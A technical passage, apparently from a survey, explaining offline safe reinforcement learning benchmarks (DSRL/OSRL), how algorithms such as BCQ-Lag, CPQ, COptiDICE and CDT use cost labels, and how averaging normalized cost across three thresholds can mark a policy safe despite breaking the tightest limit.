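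The bound concerns states and actions, where coverage matters, rather than positions on the cost-return plot. It is loose in practice. If C_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 200 times the sum of the two distances, but the discounted cost of any policy is at most 100. The bound is therefore informative only when the two distances add up to less than one half.

A simple remedy is to sample the better trajectories more often during training. Yao and colleagues found that this worked when the dataset covered the whole plot but not when the dataset was tempting, because no weighting can bring back trajectories that are absent. OASIS instead makes new ones:

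1. It trains a diffusion model on short sequences of recorded states, together with the cost and return of each sequence. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps.
2. It gives the model a recorded starting state and asks for a continuation with a low cost and a high return.
3. A second model infers which action would lead from each generated state to the next.
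4. Two further models predict the reward and cost of each step.
5. BCQ-Lag trains on the resulting synthetic dataset.

Yao and colleagues tested this on six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with tempting data and a cost threshold of 20. The table compares BCQ-Lag trained on the recorded data with BCQ-Lag trained on OASIS data. It gives return as a fraction of the highest return in the dataset and cost as a multiple of the threshold, so a cost of up to 1 is within the limit.

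| Task | Return, recorded data | Cost, recorded data | Return, OASIS data | Cost, OASIS data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Run | 0.51 | 1.96 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Car, Run | 0.96 | 2.31 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Drone, Run | 0.76 | 5.19 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Ball, Circle | 0.76 | 2.62 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Car, Circle | 0.79 | 3.25 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Drone, Circle | 0.88 | 3.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Changing the data while keeping the same learner brought the average cost within the limit in all six tasks, which no other method in the comparison achieved. Return fell slightly for the circling ball and car but severely for the running drone. The quality of the generator also matters. When Yao and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a conditional variational autoencoder, an older type of generative model, BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks.

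The averages make OASIS look safer than it was. Each covers three training runs. The average cost was 0.89 for the circling car, with a standard deviation of 0.59, and 0.79 for the running drone, with a standard deviation of 0.54. Deviations that large are possible only if at least one run in each task exceeded the limit.

Yao and colleagues also report that a policy can learn the circling-ball task from a very small amount of OASIS data, less than 2% on their scale. That scale counts the synthetic data used to train the final policy but not the recorded data used to train the generator, so the result shows only that a small, well-chosen dataset can be enough for the last stage of training. The generator may still need a long log.

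Generated data can usefully recombine recorded behaviour, for example by joining the safe start of one trajectory to the rewarding end of another, but it can't supply evidence about situations that nobody recorded. The cost of each synthetic step is a prediction, so if the cost model underestimates the danger of unfamiliar states, the policy will learn from that mistake as if it were data. Yao and colleagues prove a limit on constraint violations for policies trained this way, but the proof assumes that the generator can produce states close to those of the best safe policy, which is uncertain when the dataset has large gaps. They acknowledge that avoiding violations altogether remains difficult with imperfect data.

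### DSRL without its labels

Imitation learning researchers have also adapted DSRL by removing the rewards and costs to test whether a policy can learn safe behaviour from examples alone. They do this because methods like CPQ need a cost for every step in a log, and these costs are hard to define in areas such as surgical robotics. Burnwal and colleagues argue that it is easier to mark a whole trajectory as undesirable, and that such trajectories often accumulate anyway, for example as records of vehicle accidents.

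*SafeMIL* gave the learner 50 trajectories marked as undesirable, all with high returns and high costs, and 200 unmarked trajectories, some from the same high-cost group and some from the low-cost group. *SafeMIL* left out every trajectory with a mid-range cost. This makes the problem easier, because each unmarked trajectory is either clearly good or clearly bad.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) later objected in *OSIL* to this kind of two-way division because real trajectories have costs across the whole range. They criticised an earlier method for assuming it, although their own *SafeMIL* data had the same division. For *OSIL*, they kept every trajectory with a return in the upper half of the scale, whatever its cost, and marked 50 of the high-cost ones as undesirable.

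The new selection shows that DSRL's data are skewed towards high returns. In the Circle level 2 task for the Point robot, 673 of the dataset's 895 trajectories (75%) passed the test for high return. The mean cost of those 673 was 130, well above 80, the highest threshold Liu and colleagues use for that task. A learner that copies these trajectories will earn a high return but exceed the cost limit.

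*OSIL* reports some costs that are hard to reconcile with DSRL's documentation. Its undesirable trajectories have a mean cost of 616 for Walker2d and 460 for Ant, but Liu and colleagues list maximums of 300 and 250 for these datasets. The listed maximums may be wrong, or *OSIL* may have joined several episodes when splitting the arrays into trajectories. Anyone who reuses either set of figures should first recompute them from the data.

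In the Circle task, Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of examples of undesirable behaviour from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, and both their method and the methods they compared it with produced less safe policies. This is a problem for operators who have few accidents to learn from.

In the second experiment, on the same Circle task and the Point robot's Goal level 1 task, Burnwal and colleagues also included low-return trajectories in the data. None of the methods learned a safe policy. They explain that a robot can fail in many ways, such as standing still, going round in circles or heading in the wrong direction, and a few dozen examples can't represent them all. The good results in the main experiments therefore depend on having removed the failures beforehand. Without reward labels, a real user would need another way to remove them.

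Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) use two kinds of good demonstration in *DexDICE* instead of bad ones. One set is safe but may be slow, and the other is effective but may be unsafe. They argue that demonstrations that are both safe and effective are often too costly to collect, whereas separate sets are common. On a cost-return plot, the safe set would tend to lie on the left and the effective set near the top.

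The method imitates the effective demonstrations as closely as possible while taking only actions that the safe demonstrators also took in similar situations. This works only if the two sets overlap in states and actions. Suppose the safe drivers always took the back roads and the fast drivers always took the motorway. The learner would find no action that both groups had taken, even if the two sets had ideal positions on the plot. If the overlap is small, the method can still find the closest safe approximation of the fast drivers' behaviour, though it may be poor.

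Scores from *SafeMIL* and *OSIL* are not comparable with DSRL's because both studies use different data and measure cost relative to a reference policy trained with the true labels. In these studies, a "normalized cost" of 0 means that a policy incurred as much cost as the reference policy, while in DSRL it means that the policy incurred no cost.

### Other collections

OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, can also be used to build datasets with cost labels. The example on its *Offline Algorithms* documentation page trains one policy with PPO, which ignores cost, and another with the Lagrangian version of PPO, which accounts for it, then records 500,000 steps from each. A mixture like this would probably form two clusters on a cost-return plot, whereas DSRL's moving threshold and density filter produce a broad cloud. The advantage is that users can directly control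 how much of the data comes from each policy.

Raising a parameter called β increases the number of safe trajectories in a dataset. OmniSafe tested four offline methods on two Circle tasks with β set to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and a cost limit of 25.

Raising the share of safe trajectories made a large difference for VAE-BC, a method that mainly copies the data. In the Point robot's task, the method's average cost fell from 110 to 62 and then to 41, while its return fell only from 43.7 to 40.2. Other methods responded less regularly. In the same task, COptiDICE had a cost of 67 at the lowest setting and 70 at the highest. More safe trajectories helped most of these methods, but all 24 combinations of method, task and setting exceeded the cost limit, the best of them by 65%.

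Like DSRL's, these data come from simulators. Seo and colleagues also trained policies for a real mobile robot, using demonstrations by people steering it remotely, and report that their method substantially outperformed the alternatives. This experiment is closer to the intended use of offline learning. But the method works without rewards or costs, so the experiment doesn't test the algorithms that need a cost for every step.

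DSRL also covers a narrow range of tasks. Each task has a single learner, even where other cars share the road, so the datasets can't show how several learning agents would affect one another's safety. The observations are lists of 7 to 261 numbers, and no task requires a policy to recognise a hazard in a camera image. In the 2023 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues listed their reliance on three simulators as a limitation and asked other researchers to contribute more diverse datasets, ideally from the real world.

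## How the baseline algorithms use cost labels

Every step in a DSRL dataset has a cost label, but the algorithms in OSRL use the labels at different stages, and one does not use them. The table lists the seven algorithms that Liu and colleagues compare.

| Algorithm | What it does with the cost labels | What the threshold κ does |
|---|---|---|
| BC-All | Nothing | Nothing |
| BC-Safe | Adds up the cost of each trajectory | Selects the training data |
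| BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag | Trains a cost critic | Determines how heavily predicted cost counts against reward |
| CPQ | Trains a cost critic | Rules out individual actions |
| COptiDICE | Estimates the cost of a reweighted dataset | Limits the weights |
| CDT | Computes the cost still to come at each step | Serves as an input to the finished policy |

### Copying recorded actions

Behaviour cloning (BC) trains a policy to reproduce the actions in the data:

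$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

Here D is the dataset and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. Neither reward nor cost appears in the formula. BC-All applies it to every trajectory, so the cost of the resulting policy depends on the mix of behaviour in the data, which in DSRL depends partly on the density filter. Imitating many drivers at once may also produce behaviour that none of them showed. For example, if half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that predicts the average action steers into it.

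BC-Safe applies the same formula only to trajectories with an episodic cost of at most κ. It never predicts cost, so it avoids the errors of a cost critic. It also has a safety margin, because the average cost of the selected trajectories is usually below κ. For example, if κ is 20 and the selected costs are spread evenly from 0 to 20, a good copy would have an average cost of about 10 in a largely deterministic task, although copying errors can use up this margin.

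However, this selection wastes data. With κ = 20, BC-Safe discards an entire trajectory with a cost of 21, even though hundreds of its steps may have been good. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) argue in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that dropping unsafe data removes high-reward steps and leads to a worse policy. Ideally, a method would combine good stretches from safe and unsafe trajectories. BC-Safe also weights all safe trajectories equally, including those with almost no return.

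Xu and colleagues used a different version of BC-Safe. Their data came from one safe policy and one unsafe policy, and they copied everything the safe policy did. DSRL doesn't record which policy produced a trajectory, so Liu and colleagues have to select trajectories by cost. Their version therefore includes episodes in which an unsafe policy happened to incur low cost. Both versions test whether a more elaborate method does better than copying.

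How much the cost labels matter depends on the dataset and the cost threshold κ. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* measures this with ε, the highest return among trajectories with a cost of at most κ minus the highest return among those with a cost of at least κ. If the best trajectory within the limit has a return of 100 and the best one above it has a return of 120, ε is −20, and an algorithm that maximizes reward alone will probably exceed the limit. In one experiment, removing the high-return trajectories above the threshold made ε positive, and ordinary offline algorithms, which ignore cost, became much safer. Values of ε are comparable only within a single task, and trajectories that did well by chance can distort them.

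### Two critics and a multiplier

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag can learn from the whole dataset. Each trains a reward critic Q_r and a cost critic Q_c, which predict the reward and cost that will follow an action. For a recorded step from state s to state s′, with reward r and cost c, Xu and colleagues give the training targets as

$$Q_r(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q_r(s',a')\right],\qquad Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q_c(s',a')\right].$$

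The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The next action a′ comes from the policy in training, so the critics describe that policy, and their targets shift whenever it changes. The policy should then solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[Q_r(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right]\le \ell\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{dist}(\pi,\pi_\beta)\le\xi .$$

The averages are taken over recorded states and the new policy's actions. The limit ℓ corresponds to κ, but applies to discounted cost. The last condition keeps the policy within a small distance ξ of the behaviour policy π_β, because the critics are unreliable for unfamiliar actions.

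BCQ and BEAR stay close to the data in different ways. BCQ, by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model to produce actions like the recorded ones, then adjusts them slightly to earn more reward. BEAR measures the distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, and penalises the policy if the distance is too large.

"Lag" stands for Lagrangian, as in FSRL's online algorithms. Leaving aside the condition on distance, the problem becomes

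$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\left(Q_c(s,a)-\ell\right)\right].$$

The multiplier λ is the amount subtracted from the predicted reward for each unit of predicted cost. Suppose overtaking has a predicted reward of 100 and a predicted cost of 5, while staying in lane has a predicted reward of 80 and a predicted cost of 1. With λ = 4, overtaking scores 100 − 20 = 80 and staying in lane scores 76. With λ = 6, the scores are 70 and 74, so the policy stays in lane.

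OSRL sets λ with the same kind of PID controller that FSRL uses during data collection. Liu and colleagues set its constants to 0.1 for the current excess over the limit, 0.003 for the accumulated excess and 0.001 for the latest change. The excess is now

$$e_k=\bar Q_{c,k}-\ell ,$$

where Q̄ with the subscripts c and k is the average predicted cost at update k. If the prediction stays 3 above the limit, λ is about 0.3 after the first update and 9.3 after 1,000. Almost all of the increase comes from the accumulated excess, so even a small excess eventually leads to a heavy penalty.

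In FSRL, the controller adjusts λ using the cost of new episodes, but offline it has only the critic's estimate, and nothing in the training process reveals when that estimate is wrong. Suppose the policy's true discounted cost is 1 above the limit, but the critic underestimates it by 1.5. The controller then receives an error of −0.5 and lowers λ to zero, so the policy is trained only to maximize reward. If the critic instead overestimated the cost by 1.5, the controller would keep raising λ until the true cost was 1.5 below the limit.

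The critic can underestimate costs even if its errors average zero. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) attributes these underestimates to the search for low-cost actions. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 5, and the critic independently predicts 4 or 6 for each, with equal probability. The lower prediction is 4 three times out of four, so its average is 4.5. If a policy picks the action with the lower prediction, the critic will underestimate its cost on average.

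Xu and colleagues also argue that the constraints on cost and on distance from the data can conflict. If half the recorded behaviour is unsafe, a policy can't both match the data closely and avoid the unsafe half. In their experiments, BEAR-Lag had one multiplier for cost and another for distance. The two rose in turn as the method tried to satisfy each constraint, until reward had little influence on the policy. BCQ-Lag did better, but its performance fluctuated during training.

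Some of this instability arises because the policy depends on both critics and on λ, while the critics' targets depend on the policy. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) avoids this circular dependence by learning the lowest cost that any policy could achieve from each state, which doesn't depend on the policy being trained.

### Converting an episodic threshold for a discounted critic

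DSRL's thresholds limit the undiscounted total cost of an episode, but the kind of critic described above predicts discounted cost. Xu and colleagues did not have this mismatch in their own experiments because they set their limit on discounted cost.

*Feasible Actor-Critic*, a paper on online learning, gives a conversion that assumes violations are equally likely at every step. In the present notation, with N steps per episode, *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) sets

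$$\ell=\frac{\kappa}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{N}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For κ = 20, N = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the permitted rate is 0.02 per step and the second factor is almost exactly 100, so ℓ is about 2.0.

Violations often cluster, however. A car that leaves the road may take a while to get back onto it. If all 20 violations occur in consecutive steps, their discounted cost at the start of the run is

$$\frac{1-0.99^{20}}{1-0.99}\approx 18.2 .$$

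The table gives the values that a perfect critic would predict for four episodes of 1,000 steps, where the limit ℓ is 2.0. An episode can meet the threshold of 20 exactly and still have a value nine times ℓ.

| When the cost occurs | Episodic cost | Discounted cost from step 1 | Highest discounted cost from any step | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 at every step | 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
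| 1 at each of steps 1–20 | 20 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 at each of steps 501–520 | 20 | 0.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 at each of steps 501–1,000 | 500 | 0.7 | 99.3 | 49.9 |

The last episode has 25 times the permitted cost, but its discounted cost from step 1 is only 0.7 because costs 500 steps away are discounted to almost zero. It would therefore pass a test applied only at the start of the episode.

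The average over all steps gives a better indication, except when the cost comes near the start. This helps BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, whose constraint averages over recorded states from all stages of an episode. But those states come from other policies, so if the data contain many states close to hazards, the average may be high even for a policy that would rarely go near one.

The converted limit also depends on episode length. In the running ball's 100-step task, κ = 20 becomes about 12.7. An error of 1 in predicted cost is then 8% of the limit, compared with 50% in the 1,000-step task.

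Liu and colleagues list the thresholds as episodic costs, but neither their paper nor the *OSRL* README explains what limit the critics use. The limit matters when comparing implementations, because a program that applied a limit of 20 directly to discounted cost in the longer task would allow a violation rate of 0.2 per step, or an episodic cost of about 200.

### CPQ: treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

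Xu and colleagues designed constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ) to avoid the conflict between staying safe and staying close to the data. CPQ raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions until they fail the safety test, so a single test excludes both dangerous and unfamiliar actions without a separate condition on distance from the data.

CPQ first trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the data to recognise unfamiliar actions. This network compresses each action, given the state, into a probability distribution over short codes, and learns to reconstruct the action from a code. Training also keeps the distributions for recorded actions close to a standard normal distribution. CPQ treats a new action as unfamiliar if its distribution is further from the standard normal than a chosen distance d.

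Training then has three parts:

1. **The cost critic** minimises its usual squared prediction error minus α times the average predicted cost of unfamiliar actions ν:

$$\min_{Q_c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_c-Q_c\big)^2\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\in D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

   Here 𝒯^π Q_c is the training target given earlier. The algorithm increases α until the average predicted cost of unfamiliar actions exceeds 1.5ℓ.

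2. **The reward critic** counts future reward only through actions that pass the cost test:

$$Q_r(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[Q_r(s',a')\,\mathbb{1}_{\{Q_c(s',a')\le\ell\}}\big].$$

   The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

3. **The policy** maximises the average of 𝟙(Q_c(s,a) ≤ ℓ) Q_r(s,a) over recorded states.

An invented example with ℓ = 2.0 shows the effect on three actions in one state.

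| Action | In the data? | Predicted reward | Predicted cost without the α term | Predicted cost with the α term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Yes | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overtake | Yes | 60 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Cut across two lanes | No | 90 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Without the α term, the policy would cut across two lanes, although the data doesn't support that action's low predicted cost. With the term, the action's value counts as zero and the policy overtakes instead. But the critic is smooth, so raising its output for one action can also raise it for similar ones. If the predicted cost of overtaking rises from 1.8 to 2.1, the value of overtaking also counts as zero and the policy brakes. Xu and colleagues report that CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit because the autoencoder misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar. They also tried using the altered critic with a multiplier, as in BCQ-Lag,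 but found that this worked poorly.

If every action in a state has a predicted cost above ℓ, every product in part 3 is zero. The policy then has no basis for choosing a minor scrape over a serious crash, even though that choice would matter most in such a state. Counting a forbidden action as zero is also pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. In MetaDrive, however, leaving the road can end an episode with a reward of −5. If a safe action has a negative predicted reward, a forbidden action looks better than the safe one.

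CPQ also applies the same limit to every action, regardless of the cost so far. With ℓ = 2.0, it would reject an action that led to the run of 20 violations, even if the rest of the episode had no cost and the total stayed within the threshold. A car whose total cost had already reached the threshold could still take an action with a discounted cost of 1.9. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* makes this criticism of several earlier methods, including CPQ. It argues that constraints at individual steps lose information about the trajectory's total cost, which often leads to policies that are either too cautious or unsafe.

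Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough α raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions above the limit, and that the final policy then meets the limit in recorded states. The proof divides by each action's probability under the behaviour policy, so it applies to actions that are rare in the data but not to those that are absent. The guarantee is for predicted cost, so its practical value depends on how accurately the critic predicts the cost of familiar actions.

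### COptiDICE: reweighting the data

*COptiDICE* (2022), by Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, starts from the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. If the recorded shares are d_D(s,a) and a better policy would have the shares d(s,a), the ratio between them is a weight:

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)} .$$

A weight of 2 means that the better policy would take this action in this state twice as often as it was taken in the data. COptiDICE searches for the weights first and derives the policy from them.

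*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the problem that OptiDICE, the version without a cost limit, solves:

$$\max_{w\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_D}\left[w(s,a)\,r(s,a)\right]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_D}\left[f(w(s,a))\right].$$

The first term is the average reward in the reweighted data. In the second, f is a convex function that penalises weights far from 1, and α controls how strongly the method stays close to the data. The weights must also describe behaviour that is possible in the task, so how often each state is visited has to match how often episodes start there or reach it from an earlier step. For example, a driver can't cross a bridge twice as often without also driving more often on the road that leads to it.

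COptiDICE adds a limit on the average of w(s,a)c(s,a), the cost in the reweighted data. Because the weights describe shares of time, it limits cost per step. Assuming cost is spread evenly across steps, κ = 20 over 1,000 steps becomes 0.02 per step.

For example, half the recorded steps on a road might be slow, with a reward of 1 and no cost, and half fast, with a reward of 2 and an average cost of 0.1. The average cost over all steps is then 0.05. To meet a limit of 0.02, only a fifth of the steps can be fast, so the weight of the fast steps falls to 0.4 and that of the slow steps rises to 1.6. The average reward is then 1.2. This calculation ignores the penalty f, which would pull both weights towards 1.

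The cost estimate comes from a finite sample and may be too low, so Lee and colleagues constrain an upper bound on it. They consider other versions of the data that are statistically close to the recorded one and use the version with the highest estimated cost. In this version, the weight of a sample x is

$$\tilde p(x)\ \propto\ d_D(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{z(x)}{\tau}\right),$$

where z(x) is the sample's contribution to the cost estimate and τ is a positive number that the algorithm learns. Suppose four equally common samples contribute 0, 0, 0 and 8. Their ordinary average is 2. With τ = 8, the last sample has e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of each of the others, and the average rises to 3.8. If one rare sample accounts for most of the cost, the bound is therefore well above the average, and the method has to be more cautious.

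The bound can only give more weight to accidents that are in the data. If d_D(x) is zero, the new weight is also zero, however dangerous x is. A log without any accidents on icy roads would therefore lead to a low bound for driving on ice.

After computing the weights, COptiDICE needs a policy that produces the corresponding behaviour. A common approach is to train the policy to imitate the actions in the data, with each action weighted by w(s,a). BC-Safe is similar but in effect gives whole trajectories a weight of 0 or 1, while COptiDICE can keep the good steps of an unsafe trajectory and give the rest less weight. Both share the main weakness of imitation, which is that the cost limit applies to the selected or reweighted data, so the policy's actual cost can be higher if its mistakes take it to states outside that data.

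α is also hard to choose. A large α keeps the weights close to 1, so the policy resembles the data and has a similar cost unless the constraint moves it away from the data. A small α may put most of the weight on a few samples, so that both the policy and the cost estimate depend on them.

### CDT: making the threshold an input

The constrained decision transformer (CDT) has no critic and no multiplier. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next action from a sequence of earlier steps. Beside each recorded state, it places the reward and cost that the rest of the trajectory went on to accumulate:

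$$R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'},\qquad C_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} c_{t'} .$$

Here T is the last step. If a car earned 80 more units of reward and incurred 10 more units of cost after a certain point, the labels at that point are 80 and 10. The network learns which actions tended to come before each pair of totals. The totals are undiscounted, so CDT can use DSRL's thresholds directly.

With o for the recent sequence of states, actions and labels, the training objective is

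$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)-\beta\,H\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\right]\right].$$

The first term is behaviour cloning with extra inputs. The second rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. H measures that randomness, and β sets its weight. θ stands for the network's parameters.

In use, the designer supplies a target return R₁ and sets the target cost C₁ to κ. After each step, the program subtracts what has happened:

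$$R_{t+1}=R_t-r_t,\qquad C_{t+1}=C_t-c_t .$$

If CDT starts with a reward target of 80 and a cost target of 10, a step with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 reduces them to 79 and 9. CDT therefore accounts for the cost so far, unlike CPQ. To apply a threshold of 40 instead of 20, the designer only has to change the initial cost target. Liu and colleagues tested three thresholds with three random seeds on 38 tasks, which requires training 342 policies if a method needs retraining for each threshold, but only 114 for CDT.

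The two targets can conflict. If no recorded trajectory earned 90 at a cost of 10 or less, the network has no example of how to respond to that request, and it might pursue the reward and ignore the cost. CDT adds artificial examples to the training data to prevent this:

1. It picks a target cost at random from the recorded range and a target return above anything recorded at that cost.
2. It finds the trajectory with the highest return among those within the target cost.
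3. It adds a copy of that trajectory with the labels shifted to match the targets.

Suppose the targets are a return of 90 and a cost of 10, and the best recorded trajectory within that cost has a return of 70 and a cost of 8. In the copy of that trajectory, every return label is 20 higher and every cost label is 2 higher. Training on the copy teaches the network to respond to an impossible pair of targets with the best recorded behaviour that stays within the cost target.

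The original experiments on five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, with κ = 10, show how much CDT depends on this step. Its average cost exceeded the threshold in all five tasks without the artificial examples, by 35% to 89%, and was below it in all five with them. A version with deterministic actions exceeded the threshold in four tasks and matched it in the fifth. Its average cost across the tasks was more than four times the threshold, mainly because of a very high cost for the running car. The H term made little difference.

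When the target cost changed, CDT's actual cost generally moved with it and stayed below it. For targets above the highest cost in the data, the actual cost levelled off. However, CDT uses the target only as an input and does not check whether an action is likely to keep the remaining cost within the target.

This matters more when outcomes depend on chance, because the search for the best trajectory within a target cost tends to pick lucky ones. To reduce this problem, the implementation samples from several trajectories near the best one and filters out those with unusual combinations of return and cost. Brahmanage and Kumar point out that in a deterministic task, a policy can stay within a limit by tracking the exact remaining budget and taking only actions whose future cost fits within it, but that this fails when outcomes are random.

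The subtraction can also produce inputs unlike any in the network's training data. Costs are never negative, so the cost labels in the data, including the artificial examples, are never negative either. If a policy with a target of 10 incurs a cost of 12, its remaining target is −2. Unless the program keeps the target from falling below zero, the network has to extrapolate just after the policy has broken the limit.

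CDT also needs the reward and cost of each step while it is in use, whereas a policy trained with BC-Safe or CPQ can act on its observations alone. A simulator supplies rewards and costs automatically, but a real car would need sensors that detect each violation as it happens.

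## How a policy is scored against the cost threshold

After training, OSRL runs the policy in the simulator and records each episode's return and cost. Their scales vary by task, so Liu and colleagues convert them to normalized reward and normalized cost. They label a policy safe or unsafe by its average normalized cost over several thresholds, so a policy can exceed the tightest threshold and still count as safe.

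### Normalized reward and normalized cost

If a policy π has an average return of R_π, its *normalized reward* is

$$R_{\text{normalized}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}} ,$$

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. If these are 20 and 120, a policy with a return of 95 scores 0.75. The *DSRL* code stores one pair of values for each task, so filtering a dataset doesn't change the scale. The 2023 version of the paper multiplied the score by 100 in its formula but not in its results.

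The score can fall outside 0 to 1. BCQ-Lag scored 1.05 on the Velocity task for the HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, so its return was higher than any recorded trajectory's. CPQ scored −1.01 on the Ant's Velocity task, so its return was far below the worst recorded trajectory's.

The highest recorded return may come from a trajectory that exceeded the cost threshold. If the best trajectory within the threshold in the example above has a return of 80, a policy that matches it scores only 0.6, even when no safe policy could do better. A score of 0.6 can therefore be excellent for one task or threshold and mediocre for another.

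*Normalized cost* is the average episodic cost C_π divided by the threshold:

$$C_{\text{normalized}}=\frac{C_\pi}{\kappa}\qquad(\kappa>0).$$

Normalized cost is a policy's average cost divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 20, an average cost of 15 gives a score of 0.75 and a cost of 30 gives 1.5. In every task, a policy counts as safe if its normalized cost is at most 1. Liu and colleagues say they defined this score differently from the reward score to make the results easier to distinguish.

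### Four levels of evaluation

Liu and colleagues propose judging algorithms on four levels, in order of importance:

1. **Safety compliance.** The policy must obey the safety constraints.
2. **Reward-seeking.** Among safe policies, one with a higher return is better.
3. **Generalization.** The algorithm should learn from imperfect data and cope with situations that the data don't cover.
4. **Outlier sensitivity.** A few misleading trajectories with high rewards and low costs should not make the policy unsafe.

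The main results use the first two levels, safety and then reward. Liu and colleagues highlight the safe policy with the highest reward in each task, so a policy with a normalized cost above 1 is excluded whatever its reward. In the Point robot's Goal level 1 task, for example, BCQ-Lag ranks first with a reward of 0.71 and a cost of 0.98. BEAR-Lag earned a slightly higher reward, 0.74, but its cost of 1.18 disqualifies it. The second level is needed because a safe policy can still be useless. On the Ant's Velocity task, CPQ had a cost of zero but a reward of −1.01.

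The filters described earlier can be used to test the other two levels. They change the training data but not the simulator, so they can't show how a policy would perform if conditions changed in use. Liu and colleagues list environmental changes and adversarial attacks among the factors that better metrics could cover.

Their description of the first level is also stricter than the score, because it says that the agent must not violate any safety constraints, whereas the score tests only whether average cost stays within the threshold. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) proposes a method that considers the safety of individual states during training, but it presents its DSRL results as evidence about average episodic cost, not as evidence that the policy satisfies the constraint in every state.

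### Three thresholds and 180 episodes

Earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning tested each algorithm under a single threshold. Liu and colleagues use three:

| Simulator | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 20 | 40 | 80 |

Because episodes differ in length, the same threshold is stricter in some tasks than in others.

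For each threshold, Liu and colleagues train with three random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices made during training. They run the final version of each policy for 20 episodes. Each score in their results therefore averages

$$3\ \text{thresholds}\times 3\ \text{seeds}\times 20\ \text{episodes}=180\ \text{episodes}.$$

If an algorithm needs retraining when the threshold changes, those episodes come from nine different policies, so the score describes the algorithm more than any single policy someone could deploy. Liu and colleagues also chose the algorithms' settings by running policies in the simulator, which a user with only logged data couldn't do.

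This procedure, called constraint variation evaluation, is meant to measure versatility, or how well an algorithm adapts to different safety requirements. A test at a single threshold could miss that an algorithm does well at a threshold of 40 but fails at 10, where safe trajectories are scarce. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds that the average across thresholds is particularly relevant for Lagrangian algorithms, such as BCQ-Lag, because their training depends on the threshold.

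The procedure was still in use in 2026. Brahmanage and Kumar kept the three thresholds, three seeds and 20 episodes. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluated RCDT, their extension of CDT, at the same thresholds but with five seeds.

### A safe score for a broken limit

Suppose a policy in a Bullet-Safety-Gym task has an episodic cost of 15 whatever the threshold. Its normalized costs are

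$$\frac{15}{10}=1.5,\qquad \frac{15}{20}=0.75,\qquad \frac{15}{40}=0.375 ,$$

and their average is 0.875. DSRL therefore marks the policy as safe, although it exceeds the tightest limit by half. The unused allowance at the two looser thresholds has offset the violation at the tightest one.

For any policy with the same average cost C at all three thresholds, the score is at most 1 when

$$C\le\frac{3}{\frac{1}{\kappa_1}+\frac{1}{\kappa_2}+\frac{1}{\kappa_3}} .$$

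The right side is the harmonic mean of the thresholds, which is about 17.1 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive and 34.3 for Safety-Gymnasium. A policy that ignores the threshold can therefore exceed the tightest threshold by up to 71% and still pass.

Policies that respond to the threshold can exceed a limit by more than policies that ignore it. Three normalized costs average at most 1 if they sum to at most 3, so a policy with almost no cost at two thresholds could have nearly three times the permitted cost at the third. The invented algorithms below all average 0.93 on a Safety-Gymnasium task.

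| Algorithm | Cost at κ = 20 | Cost at κ = 40 | Cost at κ = 80 | Average normalized cost | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the threshold | 32 | 32 | 32 | 0.93 | 2 of 3 |
| Follows the threshold | 18 | 38 | 76 | 0.93 | 3 of 3 |
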